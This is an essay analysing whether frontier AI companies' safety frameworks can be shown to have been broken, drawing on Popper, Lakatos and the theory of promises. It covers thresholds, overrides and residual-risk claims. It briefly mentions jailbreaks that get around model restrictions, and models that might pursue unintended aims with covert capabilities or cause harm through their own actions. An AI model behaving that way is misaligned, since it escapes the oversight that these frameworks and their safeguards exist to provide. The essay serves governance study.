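# Whether frontier AI safety frameworks can be shown to fail

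## What a safety framework is and what it commits a company to

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will test its most capable models for catastrophic dangers, and what it will do if it finds one. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The companies began writing them voluntarily, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

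Safety frameworks cover a short list of dangers. Three recur in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models: a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon, one that automates cyberattacks, and one that speeds up AI development by doing the work of AI researchers. Most companies leave ordinary harms, such as biased answers, to other policies. Companies share no exact definition of a catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, refers to severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses even larger harms: existential threats, or the destabilisation of global systems.

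### How the frameworks came about

METR put the idea forward in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework on September 19 of that year. Anthropic defined levels of capability, attached a set of protections to each, and promised to pause if the protections were not ready in time. It removed the general commitment to pause in February 2026. OpenAI published a trial version of its own framework in December 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write and publish frameworks, and four more joined later.

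By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve describe protections for released models and how the company will update the framework. But nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for stopping a release, and eight give conditions for stopping a model's development.

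The frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic's current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026 and is the ninth since 2023. OpenAI's newest published version, its second, is from April 2025. The company announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). For the other large developers, METR's December 2025 list includes Meta's Frontier AI Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework.

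### The if-then structure

Most frameworks are built around what the Frontier Model Forum calls an "if-then" structure. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place before going further.

A company starts with a threat model, which describes how somebody could use an AI model to cause a disaster, including who they are, what skills and money they have, and which tasks they would need help with. The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger protection. It then tests the AI model against this threshold. If the model falls below the threshold, the company goes ahead with its usual precautions. If the model reaches it, the company must add safeguards, measures that limit the harm a model can do, such as a filter on its answers or security against theft.

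Safeguards are never perfect, so some danger, called residual risk, remains once they are in place. The company has to judge whether this risk is small enough for the model to be released or for training to continue. If not, it holds the model back. The Forum's practical argument for this arrangement is that companies don't have to pay for heavy protections years before a model needs them, or start designing the rule on the day a dangerous model appears.

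Nuclear operators can judge residual risk numerically because they have long records of how often components fail. An AI company could in principle do the same by stating its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. But AI developers have little such history to calculate from, and the Forum describes their risk estimates as mostly qualitative. They tend to use phrases instead of numbers, so OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether its safeguards "appropriately mitigate" it.

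Some companies set more than one threshold for the same danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the associated risks before releasing it to customers. If a model reaches Critical, it needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The reasoning is that a sufficiently capable model can do damage without being released, through theft, misuse by staff or its own actions.

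### From a test to a release: biological weapons

OpenAI's High threshold for biology shows how the steps fit together. A model reaches it if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) who is trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means that the help has to go beyond what the person could have had anyway. OpenAI measures this against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. If it compared each model with last year's instead, every model might add only a little while the total danger grew, a problem the Forum calls "risk creep".

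Developers cannot test the threshold directly by giving novices a model and waiting to see whether they produce a pathogen, so they use substitutes. Biologists write questions about the difficult steps, and the company compares the model's long answers with those of experts. In uplift trials, people with little training attempt a harmless stand-in for the task, some with the model and some without. METR reports that for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices, tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and measured its accuracy on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology research questions. These tests measure related abilities, so somebody has to judge whether the results mean the model has reached the threshold.

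By OpenAI's assessment, its models moved closer to the threshold over a few generations. It judged that o1-preview and o1-mini could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, so it rated them "medium" under the framework it then had. It later said that deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices in versions without safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each found that pre-release tests could not rule out that a new model would help somebody make a biological weapon (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*). All three treated this as reason enough to act, without proof that the model was dangerous.

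They added tighter security, controls on how people could use the models, and real-time monitoring. Anthropic, for example, uses separate, smaller AI models called classifiers to scan users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous ones. Vetted users, such as some researchers, can get exemptions. It pays outside testers for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its restrictions. Its security staff guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without any filter.

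The last step is to decide whether to go ahead and with which safeguards. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. In 2025, all three companies released their models with the stronger protections in place.

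A case from cybersecurity shows the other outcome. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed the model's development until the right safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold eleven days later. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold, making it the first that the company had placed at that level.

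### Promises, findings and the claim about risk

The frameworks and the reports that companies publish under them contain different kinds of statements. Evidence bears on each kind differently, so it helps to distinguish them.

Many statements in these frameworks are promises about the company's own conduct, such as OpenAI's rule against releasing a High model without sufficient safeguards. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months, to show the full text to at least 200 employees, and to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures. Someone with access to the company's records could verify whether it kept these promises. Many other statements look like promises but are weaker. Anthropic describes the planned improvements in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as public goals and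 "not hard commitments". Its policy also includes recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following on its own.

A finding is a factual claim about a model. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI's conclusion about Astra is also a finding, with the opposite result. An honest and careful company can still get a finding wrong, because its tests may miss something the model can do.

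Another claim is that a company keeps risk acceptable by following its framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a version of this claim, committing the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". Under the current policy, Anthropic makes this case again in each Risk Report, where it must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight numbered claims in its section on models that might pursue aims their developers did not intend. Two of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company has thought of the important ways things could go wrong.

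This claim is by far the hardest to check. A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence for it, since even a company running a one-in-fifty risk every year would most likely avoid one in any given year. The meaning of "acceptable" is also often unclear. Bengio and colleagues found that developers lack clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk or for linking a model's capabilities to them.

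Promises, findings and risk claims can fail separately. A company that publishes a report a month late has broken a promise without making any model more dangerous. If it put a threshold in the wrong place, it could keep every promise and get every finding right while the risk was still too high. It could also get a finding wrong and still be right that the risk is low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold, which would make Anthropic wrong about the threshold.

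### What the dispute is about

Critics say that companies have worded their frameworks so that no event could contradict them. If crossing a threshold is a matter of the company's own judgement, and the company can also amend the text, it can describe almost anything it does as compliance, so readers learn little from its claim to have complied. The companies answer that they are writing rules for a technology whose next version nobody has seen. Anthropic calls its policy "a living document" and says that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough. It tried fixed lists of controls for future models and found them too rigid. The Frontier Model Forum also presents revision as part of the design, because it lets companies add dangers they did not foresee. Few on either side expect the documents to stay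 as they are. The two sides disagree about whether a company could do anything that it would have to call a failure under the text in force at the time.

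## How Popper and Lakatos describe a theory protected from refutation

Philosophers of science have long argued over a similar question about theories, which is whether anything could happen that a theory's supporters would have to accept as a refutation. Karl Popper built his account of science around this question. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher, started from Popper's ideas and revised them radically, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016).

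Popper dated his main idea to 1919. In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, he writes that he was shocked that Marxists and psychoanalysts could interpret any conceivable event as support for their theories. Einstein, by contrast, had been willing to say what would make him give up his theory. Popper concluded that anyone who proposes a scientific theory should answer the question "Under what conditions would I admit that my theory is untenable?"

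### What a theory forbids

Popper defined falsifiability precisely in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). His definition relies on "basic statements", which report that a particular thing happened at a particular place and time, such as "a glass of water has just been upset here". A theory is falsifiable if it unambiguously divides all possible basic statements, true or false, into those it contradicts, or forbids, and those it allows, with at least one statement in each group. The statements it forbids are its potential falsifiers. If a theory has no potential falsifiers, Popper does not count it as empirical science.

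One of Popper's examples is a weather forecast. "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" has no potential falsifiers, whereas "It will rain here tomorrow" has many, because any report of a dry day would contradict it. A forecast of rain before noon has even more, because it also rules out a day when rain falls only in the afternoon. It is the most informative of these forecasts and the easiest to prove wrong. Popper thought the same of scientific laws, writing that "the more they prohibit the more they say". This applies only to consistent statements, because a statement that contradicts itself forbids everything but conveys no information.

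Observations can agree with a theory and still give it very little support. Suppose somebody claims that all planets move in circles. Three sightings of a planet cannot refute this, because a circle passes through any three points that are not in a straight line, so their agreement with the claim is no evidence for it. A fourth sighting usually could refute the claim.

A falsifiable theory may be true, so Popper distinguishes falsifiability, which depends on what a theory forbids, from falsification, which depends on what people have found. He thinks overturning a theory takes an effect that other people can check, not just a few stray observations. A family of white ravens in the New York zoo would refute "all ravens are black", because anyone who doubted the report could go and look, or question the keepers if the birds had since died.

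### Four ways to rescue a theory

Popper also raised the most serious objection to his own proposal, that people can always find ways to save a theory from a bad result. He attributed these methods to an imaginary conventionalist, who believes that the laws of nature are human conventions and that observation therefore cannot refute them. He listed four of these "conventionalist stratagems" and proposed a rule against each.

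The best-known way to protect a theory from refutation is to add an ad hoc hypothesis, an extra assumption made to deal with one problem. In 1887 the physicists Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth was moving through the ether, the medium then thought to carry light, and found none. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that moving objects shrink along their direction of travel by just enough to hide the effect. Popper gave this as an example of a bad auxiliary hypothesis because he thought it only restored agreement with the experiment. He accepts a new hypothesis if adding it makes the theory rule out more than before.

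Another way to protect a theory is to change a definition. Popper mentions philosophers who treated the melting point of lead as part of what the word "lead" means. If a metal otherwise just like lead melted at a different temperature, these philosophers could say it wasn't lead, so no experiment could show that they had the melting point wrong. Popper forbids "surreptitious alterations of usage". He allows people to change definitions if they say so and then test the altered theory as if it were new.

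Supporters can also call the observations unscientific or even accuse the experimenter of lying. Popper concedes that a physicist may be right to do this when somebody reports occult phenomena. But if other people can repeat an experiment, he requires critics to accept the result or produce a counter-experiment. He allows scientists to attribute a single measurement to error if nobody can repeat it, since this does no harm.

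As a last resort, a theory's defenders can blame the theorist, claiming that a cleverer one could reconcile the theory with the evidence. The German philosopher Hugo Dingler, for example, believed that somebody would one day derive the theory of electricity from Newton's theory of gravitation. Popper's rule is to disregard proofs that nobody has yet produced.

These rules concern what people do with a theory. Popper admitted that nobody can tell from a theory's wording alone whether it is open to refutation, because its supporters could use any of the four stratagems to protect it, however it is worded. The theory is open to refutation only if they have decided not to use those stratagems.

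### Which rescues to allow

The German philosopher Hans Albert later called this kind of protection immunization. Popper adopted the word, and wrote that since people can immunize every theory, science has to exclude at least some immunizations. He did not want to exclude them all, because some had led to discoveries. He judged each one by its effect on the theory's content, meaning how much the theory forbids. He welcomed immunizations that increased the content and considered those that decreased it evasions.

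Popper's example of an evasion is how some Marxists treated the Russian Revolution. As he read Marx, a revolution begins with changes in the means of production, followed by changes in social conditions, then political power, and finally ideology. In Russia political power changed first, and the new rulers then set about changing the economy from above. Popper thought this refuted the theory. Its defenders reinterpreted it to say that economic motives and class struggle run through all of social life. The original theory ruled out the order of events seen in Russia, but it is hard to think of any order that the new version would rule out.

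### Why Lakatos judged a series of theories

Scientists never test a theory on its own. To predict where Uranus will be on a given night, an astronomer needs Newton's laws, but also the masses and positions of the other planets, an assumption that no unknown body is pulling on Uranus, and some understanding of how the telescope works. If the planet turns up somewhere else, at least one of these must be wrong, but the observation does not show which. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point at the start of the twentieth century.

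In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), Lakatos points out that what people call plain observation also depends on theory. Galileo's reports of what he saw in the sky were only as reliable as his telescope and the optical theory behind it, and his contemporaries fiercely disputed that theory.

Lakatos therefore gave up judging single theories and looked at what he called research programmes. *The Hypothesis that Saves the Day* (Boudry, 2013) summarises a programme as a "hard core" of central claims with a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses around it. For nineteenth-century astronomers, Newton's laws belonged to the core and the number of planets belonged to the belt. When a prediction failed, they changed something in the belt and kept the core. All scientists work like this, so rescuing a theory is no sign of bad science. Lakatos wanted to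 know what the theory had gained from the rescue.

Lakatos set conditions for a series of theories in which scientists produce each theory by adding to or reinterpreting the previous one to deal with some anomaly. Each theory must keep all the content of its predecessor that has not been refuted. Lakatos calls the series theoretically progressive if each new theory also predicts some new and unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if observation then confirms some of those predictions. A series that is both is progressive, and any other is degenerating.

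The new fact must have been unlikely, or even impossible, given what people believed before. Lakatos does not count it as progress if somebody who has seen one white swan predicts that the next will be white too. The two conditions also differ in how soon anyone can check them. A logician can see immediately whether a revised theory makes a new prediction, but finding out whether the prediction is right may take any amount of time.

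### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was not following the path they had calculated for it. As Mayer (2012) explains, a naive follower of Popper would have had to conclude that Newton was wrong, but astronomers changed the auxiliary hypotheses and kept Newton's laws. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France independently assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus and calculated where it must be.

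This hypothesis was ad hoc, since its purpose was to explain away an awkward result. But it also predicted something the old theory did not, a planet in a particular part of the sky. In 1846 observers in Berlin looked where Le Verrier had indicated and found Neptune, so the hypothesis met both of Lakatos's conditions.

Le Verrier later tried the same thing with Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from the calculations. He proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, closer to the Sun. This rescue was theoretically progressive too, because it predicted a planet where astronomers knew of none. They searched for Vulcan but never confirmed that it existed. Some suggested a belt of asteroids instead. According to Boudry, astronomers gave up on these ideas mainly because nobody could explain well why such objects would be invisible from Earth.

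The planet Vulcan was a respectable hypothesis that failed. Its supporters would have immunized it against refutation if they had then claimed that the planet existed but could never be seen, because that would have removed the one observation that could count against it.

Physicists did not abandon Newton's theory when the search for Vulcan failed. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit. His theory also predicted how much the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, and astronomers led by Arthur Eddington confirmed the prediction during the eclipse of 1919. Lakatos held that a theory counts as falsified only when there is a better one. The better theory has to explain everything the old one got right, predict new facts, and have some of those predictions confirmed. On this view, Mercury's orbit was only a puzzle for Newton's theory until Einstein's appeared,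 although the observations hadn't changed.

Science-Education-Research's *A Model of Science* explains that, in Lakatos's approach, a new programme that keeps making testable predictions deserves some time, though not unlimited time, even if none has succeeded yet. Lakatos never specified how much time a programme should get.

### Monster-barring

Lakatos had already studied one of Popper's stratagems, the changed definition, in *Proofs and Refutations* (1963). The work is a dialogue in a classroom, with footnotes showing that real mathematicians made many of the same moves. The class is discussing a conjecture by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, the conjecture is that

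V − E + F = 2.

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that this result holds for every polyhedron. A pupil called Alpha then describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. This has twice as many corners, edges and faces, so the result is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier had found this counterexample in the early nineteenth century, after seeing crystals enclosed in translucent crystals in a friend's mineral collection.

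Another pupil, Delta, rejects the counterexample, saying that the hollow cube is "a monster" and not a polyhedron. The class had understood a polyhedron to be a solid bounded by flat faces. Delta now defines it as a surface made up of polygons, so Alpha has only shown them two polyhedra, one inside the other, which each obey the formula. Lakatos calls this method monster-barring. Alpha asks whether Delta would dare to claim that he had always defined the word this way.

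Alpha then produces two pyramids joined along a single edge. They form one connected surface, so they satisfy Delta's new definition, but they have 6 corners, 11 edges and 8 faces, and 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Delta's definition was at least clear enough for Alpha to find a counterexample. But if Delta answered every counterexample with another definition, the formula would never be wrong, and "polyhedron" would come to mean whatever satisfies the formula.

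The teacher also has to change his position when a pupil finds a fault in one step of the proof. He says he could save face by claiming to have meant something narrower all along, but that intellectual honesty prevents him. He then announces a new version of the step, which the class goes on to attack.

### Immunizing strategies and built-in defences

Popper and Lakatos took many of their examples from physics and mathematics. In a chapter of *Here be Dragons* based on a paper he wrote with Johan Braeckman, Boudry (2011) looked at astrology, cults, psychoanalysis and alternative medicine. Boudry and Braeckman distinguish two ways a belief can become safe from criticism. An immunizing strategy is an argument that supporters bring in from outside the belief to defend it. An epistemic defence mechanism, or built-in defence, is a feature of the belief itself that protects it.

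Astrologers, for example, often phrase their predictions so loosely that many events would fit. Astrological theory doesn't require this vagueness, so it is an immunizing strategy. Freud, on the other hand, argued that people reject psychoanalysis because it threatens to expose their repressed wishes. This follows from his theory of the mind, so anyone who accepts the theory already has a reason to dismiss its critics.

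Boudry and Braeckman describe five types of protection, most of which can take either form. One is the moving target, a claim whose meaning shifts when it is challenged. When Christ did not return in 1873–74 as Jehovah's Witnesses had predicted, they said he had come, but as an invisible spirit. A variant is to switch between an exciting claim and a dull one. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel compares this to a medieval castle, whose owners lived on the pleasant open land, the bailey, and retreated to a stone tower, the motte, when somebody attacked.

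In another type, which they call postdiction, people infer a hidden cause only after seeing the result. James Randi, who investigated paranormal claims, asked a water diviner why he left his failures out of his success rate. The man replied that when he failed, his powers weren't working, so he had only been guessing. Freud similarly wrote that the amount of libido needed to make somebody ill could be known only once the illness had appeared.

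Supporters of a conspiracy theory can protect it in a different way, by counting evidence against it as evidence for it. If documents and witnesses back the official account, believers can take this as a sign of how well the conspirators have hidden what they did. The historian David Jacobs, who believes that aliens abduct people, explained the weakness of his evidence by saying that the aliens implant false memories and alter what witnesses perceive.

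Believers may also change the rules of the debate so that criticism no longer applies. For example, some practitioners of alternative medicine say that every patient is radically unique. If that were true, it would make no sense to test a treatment as researchers do, by comparing a group of patients who receive it with a group who don't.

The last type is the invisible escape clause, a hidden factor that nobody mentions until a prediction fails. An astrologer whose prediction from a date of birth fails may blame the position of the stars at conception, which is very hard to date. Some parapsychologists say that sceptical observers give off a negative force that cancels out psychic powers. If this were true, careful tests would detect no psychic powers whether or not they existed.

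Boudry acknowledges that an immunizing strategy is often hard to tell from a built-in defence. An excuse invented for one failed experiment can become part of the theory over the years. Parapsychologists now commonly describe psychic powers as elusive by nature, and nobody has the authority to decide whether this elusiveness belongs to the theory. He also warns against assuming bad faith, because these defences can look cunning even if nobody planned them, and the people who rely on them may be sincere.

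### Objections, and what is left

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn objected that scientists do not behave as Popper's account seems to require. In Lakatos's summary, Kuhn held that scientists normally work within a shared theory without questioning it and consider alternatives only in rare periods of crisis, and that it is naive to demand that they drop a theory when it is refuted. Lakatos agreed, and added that new theories are "born refuted" because they inherit many of the old theory's unsolved problems. But he thought Kuhn had made changes of theory look like religious conversions, and he offered his own conditions for telling whether a change was rational.

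In 1983 the philosopher Larry Laudan attacked the use of falsifiability to separate science from pseudoscience. He called it a "toothless wonder" because it gives scientific status to any claim that evidence could refute, including those already refuted, such as the belief that the Earth is six thousand years old. Boudry (2013), in *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error*, replies that this is easily fixed by also requiring that a theory has survived serious attempts to refute it.

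Laudan's other complaint, that people who propose such criteria use them to discredit their rivals, is harder to answer. *Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem* (Bárdos and Tuboly, 2025) reports this argument and describes how philosophers have since turned to combinations of criteria. Bárdos and Tuboly recommend looking at people's attitudes more than at any fixed method. Few would now say that falsifiability alone decides what is science.

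A different problem is that some well-protected theories are true. The philosopher Brian Keeley pointed out in 1999 that real conspirators hide evidence and spread false stories. During Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair, an investigator who strictly applied Popper's test might have dropped the idea of a conspiracy too early. Keeley advised following each theory over time and asking how much distrust it requires. Supposing that every journalist, judge and witness who disagrees is lying requires much more distrust than supposing that a few officials are.

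Philosophers have also struggled to define "ad hoc". Popper had written that FitzGerald and Lorentz's hypothesis that moving objects shrink had no testable consequences. After the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that this was a mistake, Popper added a note admitting it and said only that the hypothesis was less testable than Einstein's theory. A hypothesis that nobody can test today may become testable with better instruments. Boudry notes that Laudan even considered room for ad hoc changes a merit in a theory.

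Some of this dispute comes from using "ad hoc" in two senses. The philosophers of science Colin Howson and Peter Urbach cited the existence of Neptune as an ad hoc hypothesis that turned out well, and treated this as a difficulty for Popper. *Howson and Urbach vs Popper* (Conjectures and Refutations, 2018) replies that Popper's rule would have allowed it, since he only excluded hypotheses that make a theory less testable. If "ad hoc" just means introduced to solve a problem, there is nothing wrong with an ad hoc hypothesis.

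Boudry himself suggests looking at how people use the hypothesis. He asks whether anything limits when they may bring it in, and whether they ignore it when the results suit them. The astrologer who blames the moment of conception for a failed prediction never mentions it after a successful one. A single excuse may be reasonable, and the pattern often becomes clear only after several.

The objections are strongest against falsifiability as a definition of science, and against any rule that a theory must be abandoned as soon as something contradicts it. They are weaker against Popper's comparison of a theory's content before and after a change. People can still ask which observations would have contradicted the old version and whether they would contradict the new one. The answer shows whether the theory's defenders are now risking more or less than before. It does not settle whether the theory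 is true, as Keeley's cases show, or whether its defenders are honest. People can make the same comparison for a promise.

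## How the test applies to a promise

One objection is that a safety framework is a promise, not a theory. Evidence can show that a theory is wrong because a theory describes the world, which a promise does not do. If a company released a model that its framework required it to hold back, it would have broken its promise, but the release would not refute any claim.

Philosophers of language call this a difference in direction of fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* explains it with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A woman sends her husband to the grocery store with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists end up the same, but the husband's job is to make his trolley match his list, while the detective's is to make his list match the trolley. If both lists say "butter" and the trolley contains none, the husband should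 go back for some and the detective should cross the word out.

A promise is like the husband's shopping list. The direction of fit determines who has to correct what, but anyone can find a mismatch in the same way, by looking in the trolley. Philosophers use the term "conditions of satisfaction" to extend the idea of truth to other kinds of speech. An assertion is satisfied if it is true, an order if somebody carries it out, and a promise if the person who made it does what they said. So people can ask what would count as failure for a promise, as Popper did for theories.

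Scientists can drop a theory at will, but someone who has made a promise can take it back only if the person they made it to agrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes Thomas Hobbes's argument that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound", because he can release himself. Some philosophers reject this argument, but it poses a problem for safety frameworks. Companies address them to the general public, which has no way to grant or refuse a release, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the companies revise them unilaterally.

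### Breach conditions

A breach condition is a possible course of events in which a company has broken a commitment it published. Breach conditions play the same role for a promise as Popper's potential falsifiers play for a theory. If a commitment has no breach conditions, nothing the company does can break it.

A commitment can have breach conditions that nobody outside the company could detect. Suppose e is a record of everything an outsider has managed to observe, and C(e) is the set of all courses of events that fit this record. The record proves a breach only if every one of them lies in V:

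C(e) ⊆ V.

Outsiders can test a commitment if they could obtain at least one record that would rule out compliance. Suppose a company promises to keep its model weights on computers with no internet connection. Many possible events would break this promise, but an outsider who reads only the company's announcements will never see anything that rules out compliance. A record that makes a breach very likely is also useful, since in practice people settle for less than proof.

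V also has to contain something the company might want to do. A promise never to release a model on a Sunday rules out many possible courses of events, but the company gives up almost nothing by keeping it.

A promise to do something also needs a deadline if outsiders are to show that it was broken. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of requirement for a program, which Alpern and Schneider later defined formally. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) summarises their definitions. A "safety property", a technical term unconnected with AI safety, says that something bad never happens, and a finite record of the program's behaviour can refute it. A "liveness property" says that something good eventually happens, and no finite record can refute it because the good thing may still happen later. "We will publish our test results" is a liveness property, so a company that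 had published nothing after ten years could still say that it was going to. Anthropic's promise of a Risk Report every three to six months can be refuted, because a missed deadline breaks it. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes on monitoring programs, likewise treats safety properties as those whose violation a finite observation can establish. But outsiders see only part of what an AI company does, unlike a monitor, which normally sees what the program does.

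### Five ways to weaken the test

A company can weaken this test by changing V, limiting what outsiders observe, or switching to a different V afterwards. There are five devices for doing this, and they also appear in ordinary promises. Suppose somebody borrows £100 and promises to repay it by Friday.

The borrower could make the boundary of V vague by promising to repay the money "soon". The promise would still have content, because twenty years is clearly not soon, but nobody can say whether repaying after three weeks would break it. Vague wording does the most harm in borderline cases, which are the ones where a company is likely to be arguing about a release. The psychologist Donald Campbell observed in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) that officials might like ambiguity and a lack of concrete evidence, because these give them more control over what people say about their programmes and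 soften the criticism if a programme fails.

Or the borrower could keep the right to decide what lies in V, promising to repay the money "when I think I can afford it". American contract law has long distinguished unlimited discretion from discretion that must be used honestly. *Offers And Agreements Where The Promisor Retains An Option*, a section of Samuel Williston's treatise on contracts, explains that an agreement to pay whatever wages the employer wishes is invalid, because an unlimited choice destroys the promise. An agreement to pay what the employer considers "right and proper" can be valid, because the employer must make an honest estimate. So a company can judge its own case without emptying V. If it must judge honestly, it breaks the promise when it approves something it believes is unsafe, although outsiders may struggle to find out what it believed.

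Hiding the evidence does not change V. Suppose the borrower says he has given the money to a charity on the lender's behalf, but won't say which one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and could not determine from published documents whether the companies practise what they commit to. A company's internal procedures may be weaker or stronger than its public commitments.

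Exceptions make V smaller. "By Friday, unless I have other bills" permits some of what the original promise ruled out. An exception is not necessarily an evasion, and publishing one is more honest than using the escape clauses Boudry found in astrology, which nobody mentions until a prediction has failed. Readers can see what the company has taken out of V. Readers have reason to worry if the exceptions cover the situations for which they wanted the promise.

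Finally, the borrower could wait until Saturday and announce that the deadline is now next month. This works only if people judge him by the new promise, since he has already broken the old one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* documents revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific, and says that some companies appear to have done this without explanation.

### A rule with one forbidden case

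Companies can combine these devices, and two clauses that each look reasonable may together leave V empty. Suppose a company sets its threshold at the ability to help novices make biological weapons. It commits that if a model has crossed the threshold and the safeguards are not ready, it will not release the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments of this kind a key part of safety frameworks. There are eight possible cases, depending on whether the model has crossed the threshold, whether the safeguards are ready, and whether the company releases the model.

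| Threshold crossed? | Safeguards ready? | Model released? | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Allowed |
| No | No | Yes | Allowed |
| No | Yes | No | Allowed |
| No | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Yes | No | No | Allowed |
| Yes | No | Yes | Breach |

The rule forbids only one case, but that case is the important one. The table also shows why a record of compliance may mean little. As long as no model crosses the threshold, the company complies whatever it does. Compliance requires a sacrifice only when a model has crossed the threshold and the safeguards are not ready, because the company must then hold the model back. OpenAI was in roughly this position when it slowed work on Astra in August 2026.

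Now the company adds an override, as some real frameworks do. An override is a clause that lets named people proceed when the ordinary rule forbids it. Under the new rule, if a model has crossed the threshold and the safeguards are not ready, the company will not release it unless leadership accepts the residual risk. Whether leadership has accepted the risk is a fourth yes-or-no question, so there are now sixteen cases. The rule still forbids one of them, in which the company releases a model that has crossed the threshold, the safeguards are not ready, and leadership has not accepted the risk.

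But suppose that every release needs leadership's approval, and that approving a release counts as accepting its risk. Then leadership has accepted the risk of every model the company releases, and the forbidden case can no longer occur. Each clause seems reasonable alone, since most people would want senior staff to approve releases, and somebody has to decide whether residual risk is tolerable. Together they turn a limit on the company into a description of how it makes decisions. At most, an employee who bypassed the approval process could break the rule, but the leaders never could, and they are the people most likely to feel commercial pressure to release.

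The company could make its promise rule something out again by requiring more than a signature to accept a risk. Suppose leaders may accept a risk only if they estimate that it is below a stated level, and must publish that estimate before release. They would then break the rule if they approved a model with a higher estimate or without a published one.

### What a clean record shows

Companies also claim that the risk from their models is acceptably low. This is a claim about the world rather than a promise, so we can ask, as we would of a theory, what evidence would show it to be false. But the claim is about a probability, and even a very small risk sometimes ends in disaster. A catastrophe would therefore not strictly contradict the claim, though it could make the claim much less believable.

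The absence of a catastrophe does very little to support the claim. If the yearly risk is a constant p, the chance of n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of three years without one is 0.99³, or about 97%. With a risk of 0.01%, a hundred times smaller, it is 99.97%. Someone who initially thought these two risk levels equally likely should, after three years without a catastrophe, put the probability of the lower one at 50.7%.

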